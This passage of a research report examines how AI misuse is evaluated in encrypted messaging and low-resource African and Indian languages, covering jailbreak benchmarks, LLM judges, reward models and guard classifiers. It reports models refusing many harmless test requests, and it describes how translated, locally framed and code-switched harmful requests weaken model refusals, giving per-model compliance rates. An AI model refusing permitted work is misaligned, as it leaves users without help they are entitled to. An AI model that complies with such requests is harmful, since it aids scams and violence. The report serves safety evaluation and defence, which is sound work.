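# Evaluating AI misuse risks in closed messaging channels and low-resource languages

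## Encrypted messaging, low-resource languages and how misuse is tested

A misuse evaluation tests whether an AI system gives substantive help with harmful requests, such as writing a scam message or explaining how to build a weapon. The tester sends the model a set of these requests, grades the replies and reports how many requests the model fulfilled. Researchers built most of these tests on English text they could read, and companies did the same with most of the classifiers that detect misuse. But WhatsApp alone has about three billion users, and outsiders cannot read their personal chats. Many of these users write in languages, spellings and mixtures of languages for which little test data exists.

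### What encryption hides and what it leaves visible

With end-to-end encryption, only the sender's and recipients' devices can read a message. On WhatsApp, the sender's phone scrambles the message before it leaves. A server belonging to Meta, WhatsApp's parent company, stores the scrambled version and passes it to the recipient's phone, which unscrambles it. The keys for unscrambling messages exist only on users' devices, as the cryptographer Matthew Green explains in *WhatsApp Encryption, a Lawsuit, and a Lot of Noise* (2026), so even someone who broke into Meta's servers should be unable to read the messages there.

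Green was responding to a class action alleging that WhatsApp can secretly read nearly everyone's messages. He found no solid evidence in the complaint and argued that copying messages on that scale would almost certainly leave traces in the app, which specialists can reverse-engineer. Users still have to place some trust in the company. WhatsApp does not publish its source code, so it is hard for outsiders to confirm that the encryption works as described, as the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, also points out in *How to: Use WhatsApp* (2026).

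Encryption protects a message in transit, but a readable copy may still end up in a cloud backup held by Apple or Google. WhatsApp also does not count a chat with a business as end-to-end encrypted if the business stores its messages with Meta, and Meta receives whatever people send to Meta AI, the chatbot built into the app. Meta can therefore read a request for Meta AI to draft a scam, and it stops being able to see the draft only when the person pastes it into a private chat.

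WhatsApp also has access to metadata, the information around the messages. It holds each user's phone number and internet address, and it knows which numbers belong to which group. It can also see a group's name, description and picture, and it uses these to ban groups it suspects of, for instance, sharing child sexual abuse material. The company says it keeps no general log of who messages whom but can look this up once it has identified a problem, such as an account that sends 1,000 messages a minute. A group's name and description may be the only text the company can read without a member's help, and in many groups that text is in a language its classifiers may handle badly.

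Chat members can supply more by reporting messages. According to WhatsApp's *How to block and report someone*, a user who reports a sender or group passes on the last five messages received from it, along with the sender's or group's ID and the time and type of each message. Reports provide actual message content without legal or technical problems, but only if someone in the chat objects, so a group whose members all approve of what they are reading will generate none.

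Forwarding labels give WhatsApp little further information. WhatsApp marks a forwarded message with an arrow, and one that has passed through five or more successive forwards with a double arrow. Users can send a single-arrow message to up to five chats at a time, but a double-arrow message to only one. The message carries its forward count as a hidden number, as WABetaInfo's *How forwarding works on WhatsApp* describes, and this number contains no record of who sent the message before. Recipients can therefore see that a message was forwarded, but the company can't use the label to trace its route. The label is also easily lost. *Don’t Break the Chain*, an analysis of about 10 million messages from 1,101 public political groups in Brazil, reports that 59% of the duplicates of content WhatsApp had marked as heavily forwarded lacked the mark, and that users could easily get round the forwarding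 limits.

The company is therefore left with what Alphonso, Barbosa and colleagues (2025), in *Encrypted Messaging and Extreme Speech*, call content-neutral interventions. It can slow or limit messaging or ban users, but it cannot assess the content of an encrypted message unless a participant shares it with the company.

### Chats, groups and channels

A closed channel is a chat or group that outsiders, including researchers and usually the platform, cannot read. Messaging apps contain several kinds of space, and they are closed to quite different degrees. On WhatsApp the main ones are these:

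| Type | Who can read it | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|
| One-to-one chat | The two participants | Yes |
| Private group (up to 1,024 members) | Members, whom an administrator admits | Yes |
| Public group with an open invite link | Anyone who follows the link and joins | Yes |
| Broadcast channel (no audience limit) | Any user, and WhatsApp itself | No |

Public groups are encrypted in the same way as family chats, but a researcher can join one through a link posted on a website and read everything from then on. The Brazilian forwarding study drew on groups of this type, which attract researchers because they are easy to access. It is much harder to find out whether people behave the same way in private groups.

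WhatsApp, by contrast, treats Channels as public and reads them for safety purposes, and the law has begun to treat them as public too. In January 2026 the European Union designated WhatsApp a very large online platform because Channels had passed 45 million users in the EU. The designation obliges Meta to assess and reduce risks such as electoral manipulation. The European Commission's *Commission designates WhatsApp as Very Large Online Platform* (2026) states explicitly that the designation does not cover private messaging.

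Other apps differ in what they encrypt. Signal encrypts everything and collects as little metadata as it can. Viber encrypts individual and group chats but not its large communities or channels. Telegram applies end-to-end encryption only to one-to-one "secret chats" that users must switch on, so the company could read its groups of up to 200,000 members if it chose to moderate them.

### Why these channels matter for misuse

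The fullest account of deliberate abuse is *Covert Campaigns* (Olaizola Rosenblat, Trauthig and Woolley, 2024), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights and the University of Texas at Austin. *Covert Campaigns* studies political propagandists, defined as people who use media to deliberately manipulate public opinion. The Texas team conducted 92 interviews in eight countries in 2023 and 2024, with earlier interviews in 17 countries as background. Interviewees included working and former propagandists, fact-checkers, activists, journalists and academics. A separate survey in May 2024 covered 4,586 messaging app users in nine countries, including India, Brazil, Indonesia and the United States.

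In the interviews, operatives describe spending months or years building networks of groups, both by creating new ones and by quietly joining existing ones that formed for non-political reasons. When WhatsApp became better at detecting groups created in bulk, Indian operatives switched to slowly adding phone numbers to old groups, mixing ordinary voters with colleagues who would take turns praising the party's messages. Content also spreads from one type of channel to another. Before the 2024 Indian election, official channels of the ruling BJP carried videos with heavy anti-Muslim rhetoric. WhatsApp could read the channels and removed the posts within hours, but users had already copied the videos into encrypted groups, where the company could not see them.

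In the survey, 62% of respondents had received political content on a messaging app in the past year. Of these, 55% said at least some of it came from people or accounts they did not know, even though messaging apps are thought of as a place for friends and family. Among people who had received such content from strangers, 52% said it had influenced their opinions significantly or somewhat. This last figure may be unreliable because people are poor judges of what has changed their minds.

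Olaizola Rosenblat and colleagues treat AI mainly as an accelerator. Political strategists told the researchers that they used chatbots to produce material for different audiences, but the study did not measure how much of the circulating content was AI-generated, and the researchers considered the full effect on elections yet to be seen. They also argue against blaming encryption. Extremists do much of their organising on Telegram, mostly without end-to-end encryption, while dissidents in countries such as Venezuela depend on encrypted chats for their safety. The researchers want platforms to restrict mass broadcasting and fake accounts while leaving encryption in place.

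### Low-resource languages, code-switching and romanised text

A low-resource language is one with little digital text or labelled data for training and testing AI. Such a language may still be thriving, and it can have tens of millions of speakers but no safety test.

Even speakers of well-documented languages often write in ways that the data does not cover. Code-switching, also called code-mixing, is the use of two or more languages within one conversation or sentence. Romanised text is text in a language normally written in another script, typed in Latin letters and often without standard spelling. Here is the statement that the market will be closed tomorrow morning, in Hindi:

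| Form | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Native script | कल सुबह बाज़ार बंद रहेगा। |
| Romanised | kal subah bazaar band rahega |
| Romanised and code-switched | kal subah market closed rahega |

A Hindi speaker reads all three easily, but a language model receives largely different strings. Another writer might type "bazar" or "bzaar". The romanised word for "closed" is spelled like the English word "band", so a system that detects English words will wrongly count it as one. Romanisation and code-switching often occur together, but each can occur alone. A writer can put English words into Devanagari, the script of the first row, or type pure Hindi in Latin letters.

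Text that mixes languages is common. *Beyond Monolingual Assumptions* (Sheth, Sinha and colleagues, 2025), a review of 327 studies of code-switching, cites an estimate that 43% of the world's population is bilingual and a further 13% trilingual. Multilingual models still do worse on mixed text than on text in a single language, mainly because their training data contains too little of it. Foreign words in an English passage tend to lower a model's performance, while English words in a passage of another language often raise it. The review lists safety among the underexplored areas.

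### Three places to catch misuse

Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests, which means explicitly declining them. The usual measure of misuse risk is the harmful-compliance rate, the share of harmful requests that the model substantively fulfils, which many papers call the attack success rate. The remaining responses include deflections as well as refusals. A model deflects when it neither fulfils nor refuses a request, usually because it did not understand the request. In a language that the model handles poorly, frequent deflection can be mistaken for safety, but that protection will wear off as the model improves in the language. Grading the responses is also difficult, because testers often use an LLM judge, a language model that grades another model's responses, and the judge may read the language no better than the model being tested.

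Companies can also add a guard model, a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. It can block a request before it reaches the main model, or a reply before it reaches the user, but its accuracy depends on the language. WhatsApp's encryption doesn't usually interfere with either safeguard, because the person is writing to an AI company that can read the prompt. One exception is Private Processing, a system WhatsApp uses for some writing help, which is designed to keep the text from Meta as well. A person who runs a freely downloadable model on a private computer can also leave out the guard model.

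The remaining chance to detect misuse comes when the AI's output circulates. By then the AI company can no longer track the text, and the messaging company cannot read it. Detection has to rely on metadata, user reports, tiplines (accounts to which people forward messages they want fact-checked), data donation (research in which users consent to share messages from their own chats) or software that runs on the phone. Whether a message is harmful can also depend on how it is sent. A polite message about an unpaid delivery fee may look harmless to a guard model and become a scam only when someone sends it to 5,000 strangers with a false link. A good score on refusals is therefore weak evidence about what a detector would catch in a group chat.

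### Measuring a detector's errors

Suppose a detector scans 1,000 messages, and people who know the language have judged 100 of them harmful. These counts are invented.

| | Flagged | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 45 | 855 | 900 |

Recall is the share of harmful items that the detector flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The miss rate is the share of harmful items that it doesn't flag, here 20%, so recall and the miss rate always sum to 100%. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless items that it flags, here 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are harmful, here 80 of 125, or 64%.

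The F1 score combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, which stays low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / 1.44 ≈ 0.71

Many papers also compute F1 for the safe class and report the average of the two. In the table, F1 for the safe class is about 0.96, so the average is 0.84. This makes the detector look better than F1 for the harmful class alone would, although it still misses one harmful message in five.

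Precision also depends on how rare harmful messages are. Suppose the same detector, with the same recall and false-positive rate, scans 100,000 messages, of which 100 are harmful. It still catches 80 of them, but it now flags 4,995 harmless messages, and precision drops below 2%. Test sets often contain a larger share of harmful examples than ordinary family chats presumably do, so a false-positive rate that looks small in a paper can produce many false alarms on people's phones.

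Most detectors give each text a score and flag everything above a threshold. A detector generalises if its error rates hold on text unlike the text its developers used to build and test it. For example, the detector in the table, with the same software and threshold, might read another 1,000 messages, this time in romanised, code-switched Hindi and again with 100 harmful ones. If it flagged 50 of the harmful messages and 90 of the harmless ones, recall would fall from 80% to 50%, the false-positive rate would double to 10%, and F1 would fall from 0.71 to 0.42.

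Moving the threshold would not fix the classifier. Lowering it catches more harmful messages but also flags more harmless ones, and raising it does the reverse. In this example both kinds of error have grown, which means that the scores separate harmful from harmless text less well than before. If recall and false positives had both fallen, the scores might only have shifted downwards, and a new threshold might have fixed much of the problem. Telling these cases apart requires labelled examples of the new kind of text, which are scarce by definition in a low-resource language and even harder to collect from a private chat.

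## How models respond to harmful requests in low-resource languages

In 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* reported that the safeguards on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, were weaker in low-resource languages than in English. Marx and Dunaiski (2026), in *Multilingual Jailbreaking of LLMs Using Low-Resource Languages*, found that single translated requests had become mostly ineffective. They tested older models, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, with only 47 requests, so their result is weak evidence about current systems. In larger tests from 2026, most models refused harmful requests less often outside English, but much of what they wrote instead was useless.

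### How TukaBench works

The main evidence comes from *TukaBench* (Akinode, Li and colleagues, 2026), a test of harmful requests in seven African languages: Amharic, Chichewa, Hausa, Igbo, isiXhosa, Swahili and Yoruba. Each has more than 10 million speakers. The researchers chose languages for which they could recruit native speakers to translate and check the material, so the lowest-resource languages are missing, and the problem may well be worse there.

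The team started from JailbreakBench, a public English test with 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on similar subjects. (To jailbreak a model is to get it to do something its training should make it refuse.) From these requests and some new ones, they made five sets:

| Set | Requests per language | How the team made it |
|---|---|---|
| Plain translations | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmful requests, with their Western setting intact |
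| Harmless translations | 100 | JailbreakBench's harmless requests |
| Adapted | 100 | The same harmful requests, rewritten around African places and institutions and then translated |
| Locally written | 343 | New harmful requests, written in English by people in Nigeria and then translated and localised |
| Code-switched | 343 | The locally written requests, with English mixed into the African language |

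Each language has 986 requests, except isiXhosa, which has 643 because it has no code-switched set. Native speakers corrected machine-translated drafts of the requests. In the adapted set, a request for help cheating in online exams became one about national school exams in Uganda.

Physical harm and fraud make up 59% of the locally written set, because the writers drew on local problems such as mob justice and mobile-money scams. GPT-5.2 wrote none of these requests, but the team used it to filter out those it easily refused. Compliance rates on this set are therefore probably higher than on an unfiltered sample.

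The team sent each request to the models unchanged. GPT-4.1 then labelled every answer "jailbroken" (harmful compliance), "refused" or "deflected" (irrelevant, incomplete or evasive). Most deflections probably come from models that misunderstood the request, but a model that understands the request and changes the subject gets the same label.

### What changes outside English

Akinode and colleagues report averages for 16 models, leaving out isiXhosa because some results were missing. The averages cover the three harmful sets without code-switching and give each set equal weight.

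| | English | Six African languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful compliance | 15.8% | 17.2% |
| Refusal | 78.1% | 62.7% |
| Deflection | 6.1% | 20.1% |

Refusal is about 15 percentage points lower in the African languages than in English, and more frequent deflection accounts for nearly all of the difference. Harmful compliance is almost the same, so a tester who reported only that would miss the shift, while one who reported only refusal would see what looks like a serious safety failure.

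Individual models differ a great deal:

| Model | Compliance, English → African | Refusal, English → African | Deflection, English → African |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.9 → 32.6% | 81.0 → 43.4% | 5.0 → 24.0% |
| DeepSeek 3.2 | 11.4 → 18.5% | 83.0 → 61.1% | 5.6 → 20.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.8 → 9.3% | 90.7 → 83.1% | 3.5 → 7.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.1 → 2.4% | 76.0 → 53.6% | 21.9 → 44.0% |
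| Claude Opus 4.8 | 10.9 → 7.5% | 80.7 → 79.9% | 8.4 → 12.6% |

Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 refuse about equally often in English. In the African languages, Haiku's compliance more than doubles while Opus's falls. An English score therefore can't replace a test in the other language, even for models from the same developer. Compliance rises in ten of the 16 models and falls in six. Without Haiku's increase, average compliance would be almost the same in English and the African languages.

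Gemini 3.1 Pro deflected 21.9% of the English requests. It almost certainly did not misunderstand that many, so some of its deflection must have another cause, perhaps evasive wording. The increase in deflection from English to another language is therefore a better sign of incomprehension than the deflection rate in that language alone.

### When low compliance means incomprehension

In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages*, Anyanwu, Lemofouet and colleagues (2026) checked directly whether models with low compliance rates had understood the requests. They sent 400 harmful requests to six models in English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin, a creole that draws much of its vocabulary from English. Native speakers scored a sample of the answers separately for harm and for whether the model had understood the request.

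| Model | Language | Harmful | Refused | Understood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | English | 13% | 34% | 99% |
| Qwen3-32B | Yoruba | 1% | 1% | 8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Nigerian Pidgin | 28% | 27% | 87% |
| GPT-4o mini | English | 18% | 47% | 50% |
| GPT-4o mini | Yoruba | 41% | 1% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | English | 13% | 69% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Yoruba | 6% | 55% | 92% |

Qwen3-32B gave harmful answers least often in Yoruba, but it understood only 8% of the requests there and refused almost none. In Pidgin, which it mostly understood, it gave harmful answers about twice as often as in English. If its Yoruba improved to the level of its Pidgin and nothing else changed, it would probably give more harmful answers in Yoruba. This isn't inevitable, since Gemini 2.0 Flash understood nearly all the Yoruba requests and still refused more than half.

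The comprehension scores are rough. GPT-4o mini surely understands more than half of what people write to it in English, but short stock refusals probably lowered its score because they don't show annotators that it understood. Annotators marked 11% of Llama 3.1 8B's Yoruba answers as harmful, although they thought it had understood only 8% of the requests. The model sometimes repeated the request word for word, and a repeated insult may count as harmful whether or not the model understood it.

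*SomaliBench Eval* (Dahir, 2026) tested four small, downloadable models on 100 harmful requests and found the same confusion in Somali. Llama 3.1 8B refused every request in English and 7% in Somali. It complied with only 12% of the Somali requests, and the other 81% of its answers were off-topic, incoherent or in the wrong language. Aya 23 8B complied with fewer requests in Somali than in English (4% against 17%), even though its refusal rate fell from 83% to 5%.

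Dahir also gave the models 50 harmless Somali requests. Gemma 2 9B did best, with 62% of its answers on topic, while none of Qwen 2.5 7B's were. Gemma was also the only model whose harmful answers included coherent passages mainly in Somali, nine in all, which somebody might be able to use.

TukaBench's harmless requests show a similar pattern. GPT-4o deflected 13% of them in English, 39% in Amharic and 40% in Yoruba. Claude Opus 4.8, which looks steady on harmful requests, went from 16% in English to 39% in Yoruba. Refusals of these harmless requests were surprisingly common even in English, where GPT-5.2 refused 72%, so the differences between languages are more reliable than the absolute rates. Other tests also show a gap in basic ability. In the *African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report* (2026), every model scores higher in English than its average across 14 African languages, and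 results are weakest in the languages with the least data, such as Wolof.

When a model understands a language better, some of its deflections become refusals and some become harmful answers. On TukaBench's locally written Amharic requests, Grok 3 deflected 50% and the later Grok 4.3 deflected 27%. Refusals rose from 37% to 54%, but compliance also rose, from 13% to 18%, which accounts for roughly a quarter of the drop in deflections.

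Poor comprehension only partly explains why models refuse fewer harmful requests in low-resource languages. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) examined the internal activity of three small open models across 23 languages. Harmful and harmless requests still produced different activity in low-resource languages, but the difference was often weaker than in high-resource languages. Artificially strengthening this difference restored refusals in many of the languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that harmful requests in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili mostly produced less than 10% of the internal refusal signal produced by English requests.

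A model may correctly interpret a request in a low-resource language, and even detect that it is harmful, but still not refuse. Training on more text in that language should help a model that misinterprets requests, but it may do little for one that interprets them correctly and hasn't learned to refuse in it. The research on internal signals covers small models, so the mix of causes behind these failures may differ in the largest ones.

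### Local context, script and model generation

Akinode and colleagues conclude that requests rooted in African settings expose more failures than direct translations. Their figures support this, but they also show that much of the effect has nothing to do with language. Averaging the detailed results they published for nine of the models gives:

| Set | Compliance, English → African | Deflection, English → African |
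|---|---|---|
| Plain translations | 6 → 15% | 2 → 10% |
| Adapted | 17 → 20% | 7 → 20% |
| Locally written | 22 → 20% | 8 → 23% |

When the requests are plain translations, the models comply more than twice as often outside English. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, also finds that models are more vulnerable in languages with fewer resources. The gap disappears for locally written requests because the models already comply with more than a fifth of them in English. The overall average is nearly flat because it combines these two results.

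Models seem to have more trouble recognising a harmful request when it involves a local setting, such as a Nigerian scam or a Ugandan exam, whatever language it is in. Two features of the test could exaggerate this effect. The adapted requests tend to contain more detail than the originals, so the different wording may explain some of the gap. The GPT-5.2 filter also removed local requests that were easy to refuse, which would raise compliance in English as well. Even so, a test that is only translated from English will miss this weakness, which appears in English too.

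Among the languages in Latin script, models generally do better in those with more resources, and best in Swahili. Amharic is an exception, with far more deflection than Hausa despite having about as many resources. Language models split Amharic's Ge'ez script into many more pieces than Latin text, which the team suspects makes it harder for them to understand.

The detailed results make it doubtful that the script explains the difference. On the plain translations, the nine models deflect about as often in Amharic as in Hausa, 7% against 9%. The difference appears mainly on the locally written requests, where they deflect 37% in Amharic and 17% in Hausa. If the script were the obstacle, the models should also deflect more often on the plain Amharic translations. The gap may instead arise because requests that originated in Nigeria were harder to adapt for Ethiopia. TukaBench contains only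 one language in a non-Latin script, so it can't separate the effect of the script from everything else particular to Amharic.

Newer models usually do better. Between GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, average compliance in the African languages fell from 23.5% to 9.3%, and deflection halved. Compliance fell just as clearly between Grok 3 and Grok 4.3. But Google's open Gemma models didn't improve. Compliance rose from 15.6% in Gemma 3 27B to 16.6% in Gemma 4 31B, and deflection rose from 8.9% to 14.6%.

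Gemma 4 31B also did badly in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), which gave ten models harmful requests in seven languages along with a tool they could call. When models answered without calling the tool, 2.0% of their answers were harmful overall, but Gemma's rate in Igbo was 24.5%. Qwen 3.5 27B produced harmful answers only after calling the tool.

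There is less evidence for the most recent models. TukaBench tested Claude Sonnet 5, whose compliance barely rose, from 9.4% in English to 10.8%, while its deflection rose from 7.3% to 25.8%. It used Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.5 only as additional judges of other models' answers and did not test how they respond to harmful requests.

### What happens when English is mixed in

TukaBench's code-switched set helps separate comprehension from safety, because the English words should make a request easier for a model to follow. A small language model drafted the mixed versions, and bilingual speakers rewrote whatever sounded unnatural. The full results cover 12 models in six languages.

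Deflection fell in ten of the 12 models, including GPT-5.2, where it dropped from about 12% to 7%. Compliance also fell in eight models, usually by a few points, and rose by less than one point in three others. Better understanding seems to have led most of these models to refuse more often.

Gemini 3.1 Pro is an exception. Its deflection fell from about 60% to 9%, and its compliance rose from under 3% to 27%. Better comprehension can't fully explain the change, because the model understands English well yet complied with only about 2% of the English requests. Either mixing languages weakened its refusals, or something differed between the two test runs. Deflection rose by more than 20 points in Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen 3.5 27B, which is hard to explain if English words always help. An average across models would hide all three cases.

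### How far to trust the judge

TukaBench's main results depend on GPT-4.1 being able to read answers in all these languages. To check this, Akinode and colleagues had three native speakers per language label 250 answers in each of six languages, and took the majority label as correct. GPT-4.1 chose the same label this often:

| Swahili | Hausa | Chichewa | Yoruba | Igbo | Amharic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
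| 80% | 70% | 66% | 61% | 58% | 57% |

The judge's agreement with people in Yoruba is just below 60% in the paper's text but 60.6% in its table. With only three labels, a judge would agree with people fairly often by chance, so figures near 60% are poor. Newer judges helped only a little. Claude Opus 5 raised agreement to 69% in Yoruba but lowered it to 72% in Swahili. The task is also hard for people. In 85 of the 1,500 cases, all three native speakers chose different labels, and 36 of those cases were in Amharic.

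The judge's errors may not cancel out. Native speakers found harmful compliance in 33% of the answers they read from five models, while GPT-4.1, the judge, found an average of 18% for the same models across the three harmful sets. The native speakers saw only 50 requests, which may have been harder than average. But they found 26% of GPT-5.2's answers harmful, and the judge's average for that model was no higher than about 13% on any of the three sets. This suggests that GPT-4.1 misses many harmful answers in these languages. The native speakers labelled no English answers, so the real gap between English and the African languages may be much larger than the 1.4 points in the headline averages.

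LLM judges also struggle in Indian languages. Agreement is often measured with kappa, which corrects for chance, so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) describes a study in which kappa between people and an LLM judge averaged 0.31 when they scored single answers, and was especially low in Bengali and Odia. *IndicSafe* (2026) reports a higher kappa of about 0.64 for GPT-4o across 12 languages.

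A judge model's high agreement with a human can also come from an easy sample. Dahir's judge, a version of Claude Sonnet, agreed with him on all 74 answers he compared, but most of these were short refusals or obvious gibberish. He warns that this does not prove the judge would correctly grade partial or hedged compliance.

### Correcting for the judge's errors

If testers know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can correct the overall rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) credits this method to Rogan and Gladen (1978). The correction requires the judge's sensitivity (recall) and specificity (one minus the false-positive rate). Refusals and deflections both count as harmless here.

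The judge's "harmful" labels come from two sources, the harmful answers it catches and the harmless ones it wrongly flags:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Collecting the terms that contain the true rate gives:

observed rate = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true rate + (1 − specificity)

Subtracting (1 − specificity) from both sides and dividing then gives the correction:

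true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Take a hypothetical judge with a sensitivity of 0.70 and a specificity of 0.95 that labels 10% of answers harmful:

true rate = (0.10 + 0.95 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.95 − 1) = 0.05 / 0.65 ≈ 7.7%

Of 1,000 answers, 77 are harmful, and the judge flags 54 of them. It also flags 5% of the 923 harmless answers, or 46, for a total of 100 flagged answers. The resulting estimate of 10% is only moderately above the true rate of 7.7%, but nearly half of the flagged answers are harmless, and the judge misses 23 harmful ones.

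This judge overstates the rate of harm when the true rate is below about 14% and understates it when the true rate is higher. That threshold comes from applying a formula in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) to these numbers. At a true rate of 30%, for example, the judge would report 24.5%. It would therefore make a safe model and a dangerous one look more alike than they are.

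False alarms can also make a model seem less safe in one language than another when it isn't. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that Llama 3.1 8B gave no unsafe answers to 75 requests in English but 35 unsafe answers to 375 requests (9.3%) in five other languages. Nobody checked how accurate the judge was in those languages. If it wrongly flagged 9.3% of harmless answers, the result would be the same even if the model had given no unsafe answers. Given what other studies find, this isn't the most likely explanation, but it is consistent with the published numbers.

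To estimate sensitivity and specificity, testers need answers that both native speakers and the judge have labelled. Lee and colleagues calculate that, for one fairly accurate judge, about 200 such answers would give a margin of error of roughly five points either way. The correction divides by sensitivity plus specificity minus one, which approaches zero as the judge gets worse. If sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.1, a one-point error in the observed rate becomes a ten-point error in the corrected rate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) gives the same warning. The correction is therefore least reliable in the languages where the judge is least accurate.

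A judge's error rates measured on one model can be reused for other models only if the judge makes the same mistakes on all of them. In TukaBench, the judge's agreement with native speakers on Yoruba answers ranged from 48% for Grok 3 to 78% for GPT-5.2. Some of that spread may only reflect how many easy-to-judge refusals each model produced. These agreement rates also combine both kinds of mistake, so they can't be used directly in the formula.

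### Do reward models explain the gap?

Weak feedback during training could be one reason why refusals don't carry over between languages. Developers often teach models to refuse through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the main model is trained to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. If the reward model can't distinguish good answers from bad ones in Igbo, the main model gets little useful guidance in that language.

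In *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails*, Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues (2026) argue that this is the main cause. They reviewed 207 studies of AI safety and found that only 18 meaningfully covered low-resource languages. They report that reward models pick the better answer 49–50% of the time in low-resource languages, which is no better than chance, compared with 63–66% in high-resource ones. They conclude from this that safety training added after a model's initial training cannot work properly in low-resource languages.

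This figure is not well established. Lucas and colleagues reviewed 207 studies, but they say the figure comes mainly from one, *The Language Barrier* (2024), and that others need to replicate it. The reward models were right only about two-thirds of the time even in high-resource languages, so they may simply have been weak. The review also cites the 2024 study for an example of how GPT-5 behaves, although OpenAI didn't release GPT-5 until 2025.

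Other research also finds that reward models are less reliable in low-resource languages, but it doesn't support the number. *M-RewardBench* (2024) tested reward models in 23 languages and found that they did significantly worse outside English, and better in languages with more resources. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource Indian ones, but it also cites work in which English-trained reward models transferred well to other languages. Neither paper supports the claim that reward models do no better than chance in every low-resource language.

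The review's own figures also count against its strongest conclusion. After safety training, Meta's Llama 2 gave harmful answers 35.6% of the time in high-resource languages, down from 77.4%, and 57.0% of the time in low-resource languages, down from 80.4%. The training worked much less well in low-resource languages, but it still removed more than a quarter of the harmful answers. The 2024 study's own safety training was far less effective, leaving the low-resource rate at 78.0%. In TukaBench, Claude Opus 4.8 refused 79.9% of harmful requests in the African languages, almost the same as in English, which would be surprising if safety training could not work in these languages at all.

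## How well guard models classify harmful text across languages

A company that can't rely on its main model to refuse harmful requests in Igbo or Amharic can put a guard model in front of it to label each text as safe or unsafe. In an October 2026 test covering ten African languages, nearly half of the guard models did little better than chance.

### From text to verdict

A guard model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. It then encodes them, turning each token into a list of numbers and adjusting that list to reflect the surrounding tokens, so that "shoot" gets different numbers next to "film" than next to "neighbour". In the simplest design, a small final layer called a classification head takes a list of numbers *h* that summarises the whole text and computes

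score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

w·h means multiplying each number in *h* by its weight in *w* and adding the results. The model learns the weights *w* and the constant *b* from labelled examples. The score lies between 0 and 1, and the system flags the text if it reaches a threshold.

Developers can change a guard model's threshold without retraining the model. *BanglaVeilGuard* (2026) describes a guard for Bangla that refuses requests with an unsafe score of at least 0.43 and sends uncertain ones for review. The guard also has a setting with a threshold of 0.35 to catch more harmful requests.

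Many guard models are instead chatbots that developers have retrained to answer "safe" or "unsafe" when given a text and a list of forbidden categories. The score is the probability of the word "unsafe". If the software picks the more likely word, the threshold is 0.5 by default. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) uses this threshold for Llama Guard 3.

Four guard models come up repeatedly in multilingual tests. Their size is given in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

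| Guard model | Developer | Parameters | Training languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Meta | 8 billion | 8 |
| ShieldGemma | Google | up to 27 billion | Mainly English |
| WildGuard | Allen Institute for AI | 7 billion | English |
| PolyGuard | Academic researchers | 0.5 to 8 billion | 17 |

PolyGuard's 1.9 million training examples combine real chatbot conversations with translations of WildGuard's English data. None of the four was designed for African languages.

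### How training in one language carries over

A guard model can work in a language for which it has seen no labelled examples, which is called cross-lingual transfer. During pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of unlabelled text, a multilingual model learns to give similar numbers to texts with similar meanings. If a threat in Hausa gets roughly the same numbers as its English translation, a classification head trained on the English version will flag both.

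This fails when the model has seen too little of the language. One large collection of web text contains 2,400 megabytes of Swahili but only 5 megabytes of Wolof. In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) show how much pretraining matters. They tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible answer, on tasks that included safety classification. In Tamil, the models built on Qwen3.8 were 15.4 points less accurate than in English, while those built on Gemma 4 were only 4.0 points less accurate. The two base models already differed this way before fine-tuning. When the researchers trained Qwen3.8 themselves, replacing 2,000 of the 24,000 English examples with Tamil ones cut the gap from 19.6 points to 13.9, but no mix of data brought it close to Gemma's.

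Splitting words into many tokens can also make guard models less accurate, because the fragments mean little on their own. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, suspect this is why their guard did worse in Icelandic than in other languages in Latin script. Icelandic words take many different forms, so few of them appear whole in the tokenizer's vocabulary.

A guard trained on translated data learns what a translated threat looks like, which may not be how people in that language make threats. The harm categories usually come from English too, and may leave out local harms or describe them too vaguely. Adding local categories requires someone to decide what counts as harmful, and people can disagree about that. In one Indian dataset, a request in Marathi for help with an essay supporting British rule is labelled as identity hate, but many history teachers would consider the essay a legitimate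 assignment.

### When the threshold comes from English

A guard model's scores may shift in a new language even if it still separates harmful from harmless text. In a hypothetical example, a guard scores 100 harmful and 100 harmless messages in English, then scores good translations of the same messages.

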